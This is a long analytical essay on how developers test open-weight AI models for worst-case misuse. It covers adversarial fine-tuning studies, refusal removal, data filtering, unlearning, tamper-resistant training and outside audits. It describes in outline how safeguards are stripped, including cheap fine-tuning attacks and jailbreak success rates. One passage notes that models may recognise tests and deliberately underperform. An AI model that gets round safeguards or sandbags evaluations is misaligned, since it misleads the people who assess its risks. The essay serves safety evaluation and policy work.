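Tests of the unaltered model still matter to people who want to run it as it is. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of such tests, which the company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model had to process. They succeeded against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, and against Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time. These figures would help a hospital choose a model to sort its incoming mail, but they don't measure what a poisoner could train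 the same weights to do.

### The order of work

The safety claim determines which harms the developer should test for. OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. It did not try to make gpt-oss better at AI research, because the model was far from the danger level and a little more training was unlikely to get it there. A developer that leaves out a domain should give a reason at least as specific as this. The harms need not be catastrophic. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, so the developer of an image model would have to test whether its model could be altered to make them.

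Next, the developer decides how much money, skill, data and time to assume the adversary has, and makes the altered versions. Removing the model's refusals shows what it can already do, while training it further in biology or hacking shows how much capability an adversary could add. If the developer reports only a single combined score, readers cannot tell whether anyone who downloads an "abliterated" copy (one with its refusals removed) could use the dangerous capabilities, or only a team that can run a training programme.

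People also compress, merge and edit models. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly studied fine-tuning, and that nobody has established which changes a worst-case evaluation has to include. Testing every combination would cost too much, but the developer can at least say which changes it tried, what each was meant to show and how much effort went into it. It can do this without publishing instructions that others could follow. OpenAI, for example, described its training only in outline and did not release the altered weights.

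The developer then measures each version on proxy tasks. It should record refusals separately from wrong answers, so that readers can tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it. It should also test general ability, because a clumsy alteration can damage a model and make it fail dangerous tasks that it might perform if altered more carefully. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that results are hard to compare across studies, which use different attacks, measures and assumptions about the attacker. It tested 21 open models against nine kinds of tampering, adjusted the settings for each combination of model and tampering method, and measured both safety and usefulness in each case.

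The baselines should get the same tasks and tools, and ideally the same alterations. The test report should give the number of runs and the uncertainty in each score, and list the alterations the developer did not try.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, studied a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an adversary with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such an adversary could train an existing model much further but could not build one as good from scratch.

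OpenAI first made a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. For biology, it then trained the model to use a web browser while reasoning and to answer questions from public and internal biology datasets. Early experiments had shown that the model was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team added training material for that skill.

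The comparison models were three open-weight ones, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI's own closed model o3. For biology the team used a version of o3 that does not refuse. It also had scores from human experts on each of its four main tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
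| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers on five stages of creating a threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Work out what went wrong in experts' own unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Lower | Significantly higher |

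The altered model still fell short of the experts on the two tests that involve finding faults in protocols. The non-profit SecureBio helped run four more biology tests. Across these, the altered gpt-oss averaged about the same as o3 and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system or decodes a file to find a hidden string. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test. The altered model may have improved slightly on these, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it still scored below o3. OpenAI also tested models on five simulated networks, four of which it rated easy and one medium. Every model scored 0% on these without hints.

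The team could partly explain why extra training helped less with hacking than with biology. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. In these tests, the original model had never refused a hacking task, and the browser gave it useful information in only 4% of attempts. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches. General training had already addressed these weaknesses, so a few hundred hacking exercises did little to fix them.

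OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available from open models but did not significantly advance it, and that its hacking ability was well below the danger level. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. The argument makes separate claims about absolute risk and marginal risk, which have different weaknesses.

The argument about absolute risk is that o3 falls below OpenAI's "High" level, and the altered gpt-oss is on the whole no better than o3. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. METR (2025), an independent evaluator that reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to High because it beat the expert score on three of four biology tests, falling short only on ProtocolQA. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance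 but did not disclose them. Readers can therefore check that gpt-oss resembles o3, but not that o3 is below the High level.

The argument about marginal risk compares gpt-oss with other models, but the comparisons are biased in opposite directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival open models, so it underestimated what an attacker could already get from them, which makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was. But the version of o3 used in the biology tests did not refuse requests, which amounts to assuming that an attacker can get round all of a closed model's safeguards. If those safeguards stop some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than the comparison with o3 suggests.

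Wallace and colleagues acknowledge other possible gaps in their work. Their training sets were fairly small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They gave the model only basic tools and did not try to put back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several percentage points.

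### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Inkling and its smaller version, Inkling-Small, handle text, images and audio. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of testing.

The company's internal tests covered knowledge and practical ability in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also covered general misuse, including when the model could use tools, and a set of harmful requests paired with similar-looking harmless ones in 17 languages. Both models performed much like other open-weight models.

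Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in hacking and in the same four classes of weapon. Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and awareness of being tested. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk above what existing open models allow, and that tests of safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than in those models.

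Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran them on its weapons and hacking tests. The fine-tuned versions offered no new help and remained comparable to existing open models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines calls this a study of worst-case capabilities, but describes only the removal of refusals. OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at biology and hacking, and part of the improvement in biology came from greater ability. Inkling's altered versions show what someone could get from the existing weights by removing refusals, but not what a professional team could add with a few months of specialist training. It is fair to object that such a team might choose a stronger open model instead, but that argument requires a numerical comparison of the two models.

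*A Safe Path to Open Weights* does not report scores, name the individual dangerous-capability tests or the models in the comparison, or give the imagined adversary's budget, the number of runs or margins of error. It also does not make clear whether the outside testers worked on the altered versions. The company says it has not settled how uncertainty should affect a release decision or what evidence should justify each step towards open weights, and it plans to publish a more detailed framework. For now, readers have to take its conclusion about Inkling largely on trust, whereas with gpt-oss they can at least find the test on which the argument is weakest.

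### How rarely developers do this

In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the research institute RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly evaluate open models with methods designed for closed ones. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches, which account for the risks specific to open weights. They systematically reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none.

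The one family is probably gpt-oss. Casper, who also co-wrote the RAND study, and other colleagues write that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests done before release. This evidence is strong but circumstantial. Inkling came out too late to be included in the survey.

The survey does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. Some developers may have run tests without publishing them, and some of the models may be too weak to cause concern. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* that an evaluation should provide meaningful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. Few university groups could repeat OpenAI's study, which assumed an adversary with millions of dollars to spend on computing. A small group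 with a weak model could reasonably do much less, perhaps using a shared toolkit to remove the model's refusals and checking that the result falls far short of existing open models. Large companies whose models are only months behind the best closed models cannot justify such limited testing on these grounds.

Casper and colleagues also warn that without common tests, developers can choose their own, which gives them an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well on those tests but achieve little else.

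### How many runs a developer needs

The developer of Model M reports that M fails all five tasks. Suppose the developer ran each task ten times and M never succeeded. If M's true success rate on a task is p, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 26%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. A model that succeeds one time in four would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18.

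With 60 failures in 60 runs, the bound falls to about 5%. To bring it down to 1%, the developer needs about 300 runs, all of them failures. When every run fails, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives approximately the bound, although it slightly overstates it when there are only a few runs. One success in 60 runs raises the bound from about 5% to just under 8%.

Because the claim covers five tasks, if each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 25%. To be 95% confident that M's success rate is below 5% on every task, the developer should test each task to 99% confidence, which takes 90 runs per task without a success, or 450 in all.

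Whether a 5% success rate is low enough depends on what a failure costs the attacker. Someone who can try again freely has a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts at that rate. OpenAI considered this for gpt-oss. It estimated how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges at least once, using this formula for the share solved after k attempts:

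share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the success rate for one attempt, and α accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are equivalent to only 10 independent ones. OpenAI fitted the formula to its results and arrived at 367 attempts, an extrapolation best read as "hundreds". Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own machines, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

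The same problem affects the developer's own tests. If 60 runs all begin with the same prompt and fail at the same point, they provide much less evidence than 60 independent runs would, and the true bound is higher than 5%. More runs also cannot correct a badly chosen test. They only measure one altered version, with one set of tools, more precisely, even if a competent attacker would have built something better.

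### How these tests go wrong

A test can miss an ability because the developer did not try hard enough to bring it out. One sign of this is that the altered model still refuses some tasks. METR asked OpenAI to show which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for the version it had trained only to stop refusing. Another sign is that the altered model does worse than the original on ordinary work, which suggests the training damaged it. A third is that the developer tried only one training configuration, because the results of tampering can change a lot with the settings. The developer can check the procedure by applying it to a model known to have the ability. If the procedure fails there too, it is too weak to support a claim about any model.

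If the testing budget is too small, scores are usually still rising when it runs out. METR therefore asked for charts showing how performance changed as the model did more work on each question. In biology, scores did not improve further when OpenAI had many copies of the model answer the same question and took the most common answer. On the hacking challenges, scores kept rising with more attempts. A threat model can also assume an adversary with too few resources. METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publishes the result for others to build on.

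The easiest way to detect missing tools is to read what the model did, step by step. If it had the right idea but ran into a time limit or misread a program's output, better supporting software might be enough for it to succeed. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures were like this. OpenAI attributed them to the model's general weakness at long tasks, which may be right. But OpenAI also cites research in which software that tracks progress and assigns subtasks improved results, and it did not build such software for gpt-oss.

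Some models can tell when they are being tested, and might then behave better than in real use or deliberately do worse at dangerous tasks. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this awareness grew steadily with model size across four families, including gpt-oss. The developer should look for remarks about being tested in the model's written reasoning, and for scores that change when the same task appears in a more realistic setting. Neither check is conclusive; for example, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Fine-tuning the model to do the task may help, since it rewards success directly, but it may not always overcome deliberate underperformance.

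Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. An early version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models. In the hacking tests, OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to stop the model from looking them up. If a baseline model's score is inflated, the new release will appear to add less risk than it does, so inflated scores do not always err on the side of caution in a safety test.

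Baselines also go out of date, sometimes before the study is finished. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis of gpt-oss, which therefore compared it with only one other open-weight model, DeepSeek R1-0528. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that no model it tested had completed even an easy simulated network without hints. By July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, had nearly completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company. On that test GLM-5.2 was only about seven months behind closed models. A developer who cited the gpt-oss study today to show that open models cannot carry out long attacks would be relying on an outdated comparison.

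Each result should therefore include the date of its baselines. Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, later training, architecture, tools or release plan changes materially. For example, a company that has offered a model only through its own servers will need new tests if it wants to publish the weights, because its old ones may have covered the refusals and filters of a hosted service rather than a model that other people can alter.

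## Counting safeguards that remain in the weights

OpenAI calls its safety document for gpt-oss a model card rather than a system card because other people will build the systems that run the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some of these people will need to add safeguards to match the protection in OpenAI's hosted products. When a developer that publishes weights estimates residual risk, the risk that remains despite all safeguards, it can count only the safeguards in the weights, and only to the extent that they are hard to remove.

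*Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what AI models can do, sorts the methods by whether the developer applies them to the training data, the weights or the deployed system. Only changes to the data or the weights affect the file that people download.

### Filters and refusals

Users can leave out a published filter, so it doesn't count as a safeguard against people who are determined to do harm, but it does help prevent accidents and unskilled misuse. A school that builds a homework assistant on an open model, for example, has good reason to keep a filter for messages about self-harm, and adapting a published one is easier than training its own. Tse and colleagues commend releasing such a filter with a technical report and benchmarks, which would help the school judge how much the filter misses.

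Trained refusals stay in the weights, but training on a small number of harmful examples can undo them. Tse and colleagues note that the original model will write these examples for an attacker who prompts it in the right way. Refusals are probably this easy to remove because fine-tuning mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the change as a "wrapper" around abilities that more fine-tuning can quickly revive.

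Refusals therefore deserve credit as a safeguard when people use the official version unmodified, but very little credit against someone who can download an "abliterated" copy.

### Filtering the training data

A model cannot reveal what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and at AISI, tested whether removing hazardous biology from the training data would protect a model better than treating it afterwards. Their method has five steps:

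1. Collect examples of the unwanted knowledge. They used 24,453 documents from WMDP, a public research dataset on topics related to biological weapons but relatively harmless in themselves.
2. Have a language model extract a list of key terms from these documents.
3. Search all the training data for the terms. About 92% of the documents passed this check and stayed in without further review.
4. Have a small classifier read the rest. It scores how likely each document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the developer removes those above a threshold.
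5. Train the model from scratch on what is left.

The search takes little computation and clears most documents, so the classifier used only 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without filtering. For the two main filtered models, the team skipped the classifier on most of the training data and removed every document that the search had flagged, about 8% of the total. This removed more of the hazardous text but also many harmless documents.

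The original WMDP biology test offers four answers to each question, and always picking the longest one scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without comparing them. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores outside biology did not fall noticeably.

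The team then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of the biology text over 10,000 steps, each of which updates the weights using a small batch of examples. The filtered models still resisted, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected only after training. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles restored the knowledge in the models protected after training, but not in the filtered ones.

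This is the best published result among the methods described here, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip per hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily run it for longer. They think good training material would be harder to get, since making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. However, researchers can already apply for the biology documents. The cost would fall mainly on someone who needed more dangerous material than WMDP contains, and nobody knows how much of it an attack would require.

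Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding a safeguard called circuit breaking after training prevented this in models that attackers had not altered, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract.

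How much this matters depends on how hard the information is to find. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little when a search tool can find the right passage, because a person can find it too. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model that knows biology might search it better than one that doesn't. They know of no direct test of this idea in large models. A filter probably helps more against a plan that requires combining information from scattered papers than against one that needs a single page.

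The experiment used small models that were weaker than other open models of their size and had not been trained as chatbots. Its results do not show that filtering would work as well on a model near the frontier.

### Why filtering did little for gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. It reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, especially on biology, and cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether this made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They trained o4-mini to stop refusing, as they had done with gpt-oss, and expected it to do better on biology. But gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering had not produced "easy wins".

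This conflicts with *Deep Ignorance* less than it seems to, because the comparison with o4-mini tested the effect of halving the data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of it. If 40 documents explain a particular technique, halving them leaves 20, which may be plenty for a large model.

Model size may also matter. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many parameters as those in *Deep Ignorance*, and OpenAI trained it on trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, need more thorough filtering. The tests also differed. O'Brien and colleagues mostly measured recall of specialist facts, whereas some of OpenAI's biology tests asked the model to troubleshoot experiments, which a model can partly do with ordinary laboratory knowledge and good reasoning. gpt-oss and o4-mini may also differ in ways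 unrelated to biology data. Comparing versions of the same large model trained with and without the hazardous documents would be much more informative.

Anthropic has reported an effect between the two. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and trained models from scratch. The models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, but they kept their useful abilities. If the 33% is a share of the models' lead over guessing, two-thirds of that lead remained.

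A developer could say "we filtered the training data" about any of these three efforts. Casper and colleagues complain that model cards often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computation it spent on filtering. A reviewer needs both figures and an estimate of how much hazardous text the filter missed. The omission mattered less for gpt-oss, because OpenAI based its case for release on what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning, regardless of how well the filter had worked.

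### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering requires training a model from scratch. A developer that already has a finished model can instead try unlearning, which alters the weights to suppress particular knowledge. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model on both harmful and harmless text so that its internal activity moves away from the original pattern on harmful text but stays the same on harmless text. If this works, the model can no longer process the harmful material properly but otherwise behaves as before.

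Tamper-resistant training prepares the model for an attack. In a typical version, the developer fine-tunes a copy as an attacker would, measures how much of the harmful ability returns, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. The developer repeats this many times. A real attacker may still do something the developer did not simulate. Casper and colleagues observe that each existing method trains against only a narrow class of attacks.

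*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and described it as the first to withstand the study's own rigorous attacks. Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined such claims in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* in December 2024. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments partly because that paper and a later study by Che and colleagues had found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. TAR also made the models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

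Defences often do worse when other researchers test them because an attack has many settings, including the training data, the size of each update and the number of steps, and a defence that stops one combination can fail against another. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, while other researchers find that they fail after several hundred steps. Part of that difference may come from counting examples in one case and steps in the other. In *Deep Ignorance* each step used 16 examples, so 10,000 examples would take 625 steps. Developers should report the number of examples and the number of steps.

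Unlearning has a similar record. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that leading methods can be undone by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the forgotten topic. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have remained in the weights. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) suggests that the problem persists.

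These methods can still add protection to filtering. Circuit breaking made O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models more resistant to prompts containing worked examples and to direct interference with their internal activity. The team also tried to teach the models false biology by training them on hazardous documents that a language model had rewritten to include errors. This worked less well and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because it made them better at guessing.

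### Withholding part of the model

A newer approach lets the model learn the hazardous material but confines it to a part that the developer can delete. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called GRAM, which adds a small group of extra neurons, a module, to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module learns from it more often than the general weights do. Deleting the module afterwards removes most of what the model learned about virology.

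A developer could publish the model without the module and still offer the complete version to approved laboratories from its own servers. With filtering, it would have to train a second model to do this. But unlike filtering, this approach creates a module that the developer would have to keep secret permanently, because anyone who stole it could add it to the public weights and fully restore the ability.

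In the main experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Deleting the modules worked nearly as well as filtering the sensitive text out of the training data. When the researchers fine-tuned the models to recover the lost abilities, deletion also held up about as well as filtering, but a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost completely.

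GRAM may also cope better with imperfect labels, which no developer can avoid when labeling trillions of tokens. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, GRAM isolated the sensitive subjects better than filtering did.

The researchers tested models of up to 5 billion parameters and found that removal worked better in larger models, relative to ordinary models of the same size. They measured this by how early in training the ordinary model had reached the same virology score. In absolute terms, the larger models still predicted virology text better than the smaller ones after removal, and a safety claim about what an attacker can do depends on that absolute level.

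The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, says it has not tried GRAM at frontier scale or used it in any Claude model. GRAM merits a larger trial, but developers cannot yet count it as a safeguard.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has worked less well for general behaviour such as rudeness, which a model can learn without any particular document. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts.

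Much of biology fits the first description. A model can write letters, summarise contracts and fix software without knowing how a particular virus spreads between mammals. A search for technical terms will find most of the documents that explain this.

Hacking relies more on skills that the model needs for ordinary work. A lesson on preventing a memory error has to explain how the error arises, and the public record of a repaired flaw also describes the flaw. Removing all such material would make the model worse at writing secure software. It might not prevent hacking either, because a model that can read code, run it and interpret the results may find flaws by itself. Developers are also working hard, for commercial reasons, to fix the poor planning and clumsy tool use that held back the altered gpt-oss, and filtering out security text would not prevent those improvements.

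Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence as an open problem for filtering. Anthropic warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate by any method. GRAM's tests included cybersecurity, but a model that predicts security articles badly might still be able to break into a computer.

Filtering biology out of the training data also removes useful knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models still knew school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because they overlap with the hazardous topics. The experiment therefore does not show how much less useful the models would be to a vaccine researcher. A narrower filter would preserve more useful knowledge, but Casper and colleagues report that removing whole fields of science has worked better than removing niche topics.

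### How much credit a safeguard earns

A reviewer should give a safeguard no credit until the developer shows how much effort it takes to remove. The developer should state the attack budget in money, time, skill and training material as well as in steps and tokens, and that budget should match the adversary in the safety claim. The claim for the imaginary Model M assumes a group with $1 million and six months, so an attack lasting 17 hours on two chips is weak evidence of what that group could do. Testers should also at least combine fine-tuning with supplying the model with relevant documents afterwards, since no defence in *Deep Ignorance* survived that combination.

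Someone other than the developer should also make a serious attempt to remove the safeguard. TAR's history shows why, and the same reasoning applies to filtering and GRAM, because their inventors ran the tests described here. *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, was peer reviewed for ICLR 2026, but reviewing a paper is no substitute for attacking the model. They have released their models, so other researchers can try this.

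Even a durable safeguard achieves little if attackers can easily get the same ability elsewhere. An attacker will normally remove the safeguard or use another source, whichever is cheaper. If restoring the biology knowledge missing from M costs $30,000, but removing the refusals from an equally capable public model costs $500, M's safeguard adds at most $500 to the attacker's costs. Publishing M may still be reasonable because it adds little risk, but the safeguard is not the reason.

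Now suppose the cheapest alternative costs $2 million. The safeguard raises the price of the ability to $30,000, which a graduate student with $1,000 can't afford but the group in M's claim easily can. If that group published a copy of the model with the safeguard removed, the student could use it too. The developer should therefore compare the cost of removal with the budget of the richest group likely to share its work.

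Developers can also count the same safeguard twice. If M fails its five tasks after a strong attempt to restore the missing knowledge, that result already includes the benefit of the filter. It would be an error to lower the estimate of residual risk again because M has a filter. The filter can still help explain why M failed, which makes it more believable that M would also fail the tasks after attacks nobody tried.

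Tse and colleagues want residual risk estimates to carry wider uncertainty for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody can be sure how long the safeguards will last. For M, the developer could give one estimate that assumes the filter holds and another that assumes someone restores the knowledge. If the risk is acceptable only under the first assumption, the decision to publish depends entirely on the filter, and the reviewer should insist on an independent attack with the full $1 million budget before accepting it.

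## Having the evidence checked by others

Outsiders need a copy of the weights to attack Model M's filter, and before release only the developer can give them one. After release anyone can attack it, but a bad result comes too late to prevent the release. Whether an outside check can affect the decision therefore depends on what the developer shares beforehand, with whom and on what terms.

### What a checker can learn at each level of access

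Suppose the developer lets a laboratory send prompts to M but gives it no other access. If M completes one of the five tasks in the developer's safety claim, the laboratory has shown that the claim is wrong. If M refuses or fails, the laboratory has learned much less, because a different prompt might have worked and it has not tested an altered copy. It may not even know whether M refused or a filter on the developer's server blocked the response.

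Some developers also offer fine-tuning on their own servers. The laboratory sends in training examples and then questions the resulting model, so it can train away M's refusals and find out what M can answer without them. But the developer controls the settings and may reject some of the examples. For instance, it might reject virology texts from a laboratory that wants to test whether M can relearn virology. If an attack fails under these restrictions, nobody can tell whether M is resistant to it or the restrictions weakened it.

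With the weights on its own machines, the laboratory can try any alteration it has the resources to make. It can combine fine-tuning with relevant documents, or merge M with a strong biology model, which M's developer assumed nobody would do. It can also compute a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. Comparing this with the hash of the published file shows whether the developer released the version the laboratory tested.

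The weights reveal little about how the developer made the model, so a checker also needs training records. These can show what a data filter removed, whether test questions leaked into the training data, and how many attacks the developer tried before choosing which to report. For example, The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Beijing company Moonshot AI of training its open-weight model Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on those outputs would have seen few good examples of hacking, and K3 did prove weaker at hacking than its general scores suggested. This is weak evidence for the accusation, because a model can be bad at hacking for many other reasons. Training records would come much closer to settling the question.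 The answer also matters for safety, because if K3 is weak at hacking only for lack of examples, someone else could supply them.

Staff can tell auditors things that records may leave out, such as why they dropped a test or whether a deadline cut the work short. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving auditors access to a model's internals, training processes, governance records and staff, in proportion to what each audit is meant to establish. To protect trade secrets, a company could show some documents to only part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The proposal comes from AVERI, an AI auditing institute, with co-authors from more than 20 other organisations. They wrote it for closed models, partly to get round access problems that open models do not always have. Publishing the weights gives auditors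 access to the model's internals, but only after the decision to release, and it does not give them access to training records or staff.

### What makes a checker independent

An auditor with full access may still have reason to go easy on the developer, which usually pays for the audit and can hire someone else next time. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that companies cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and they want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

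Government institutes do not depend on developers' fees, but governments have their own interests. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce, and in its published evaluations of Chinese models it emphasizes how far they trail American ones. This is a reason to examine how it chooses its tests.

In an evaluation published in May, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked about two months behind. Some of CAISI's tests were not public. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked out the ones on which V4 Pro happened to do badly, although it still decided which tests to include. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to prefer tests that made its model look capable. When the question is whether a model can help make a weapon, the developer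 benefits from a low score, so it may choose tests that make the model look less capable than it is.

Whether checkers can publish their findings matters as much as which tests they run. Developers who give outsiders special access usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and Brundage and colleagues note that the developers can strongly influence when and whether the results appear. A checker who needs the developer's permission to publish can warn only the developer until that permission is given. For an open release, the contract should let the checker publish before the weights are released.

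Seeing a draft lets the developer correct mistakes and point out details that would help an attacker, but the developer should not be able to rewrite the conclusions. Reviewers can, for example, give it a fixed number of days to comment and publish any remaining objections alongside the findings.

A competitor can be independent of the developer and still have a stake in the result. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude and chose the attacks, so although its figures may well be right, they will deserve more weight once someone without a rival product has reproduced them. The paper also cites a CAISI assessment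 from 12 days earlier, which ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for hacking. That assessment supports Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities, but not its figures for the safeguards.

### Kimi K3, four days before release

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared between those dates, on 23 July.

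The two institutes used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each flaw the model has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, up to arbitrary code execution, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The other test, called "The Last Ones", is the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that AISI had already used on GLM-5.2. The ExploitBench average for the leading American models comes from The Decoder:

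| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, but still far behind the best closed models. It finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

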